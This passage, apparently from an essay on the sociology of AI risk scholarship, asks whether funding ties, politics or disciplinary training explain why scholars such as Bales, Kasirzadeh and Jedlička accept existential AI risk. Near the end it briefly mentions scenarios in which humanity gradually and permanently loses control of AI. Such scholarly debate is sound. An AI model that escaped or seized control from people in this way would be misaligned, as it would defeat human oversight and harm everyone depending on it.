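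The evidence that politics explains these scholars' conclusions is mixed. Bales wrote the polycrisis paper at an institute that gets most of its money from Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, and several of Kulveit's co-authors work on AI safety, so group loyalty would predict their conclusions. Group loyalty is a weaker explanation for Cremer and Kemp, who criticise the same donors and still want extinction studied. Kasirzadeh draws on both communities and argues that separating social from existential risk lets dangers that fall between the two go unnoticed.

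Scholars who share the critics' concern with power, inequality and institutional failure can therefore reach existential conclusions, so sharing those values doesn't determine which conclusion a scholar reaches. The evidence that academic training explains the difference is weaker. Kasirzadeh, Bales and Vredenburgh are philosophers, who may be more used to asking what is possible than anthropologists who study what people do at work. But Jedlička, who relies most heavily on sociology and the history of technology, accepts that humanity could permanently lose control of AI, despite thinking that the gradual scenarios are unlikely to unfold as described.
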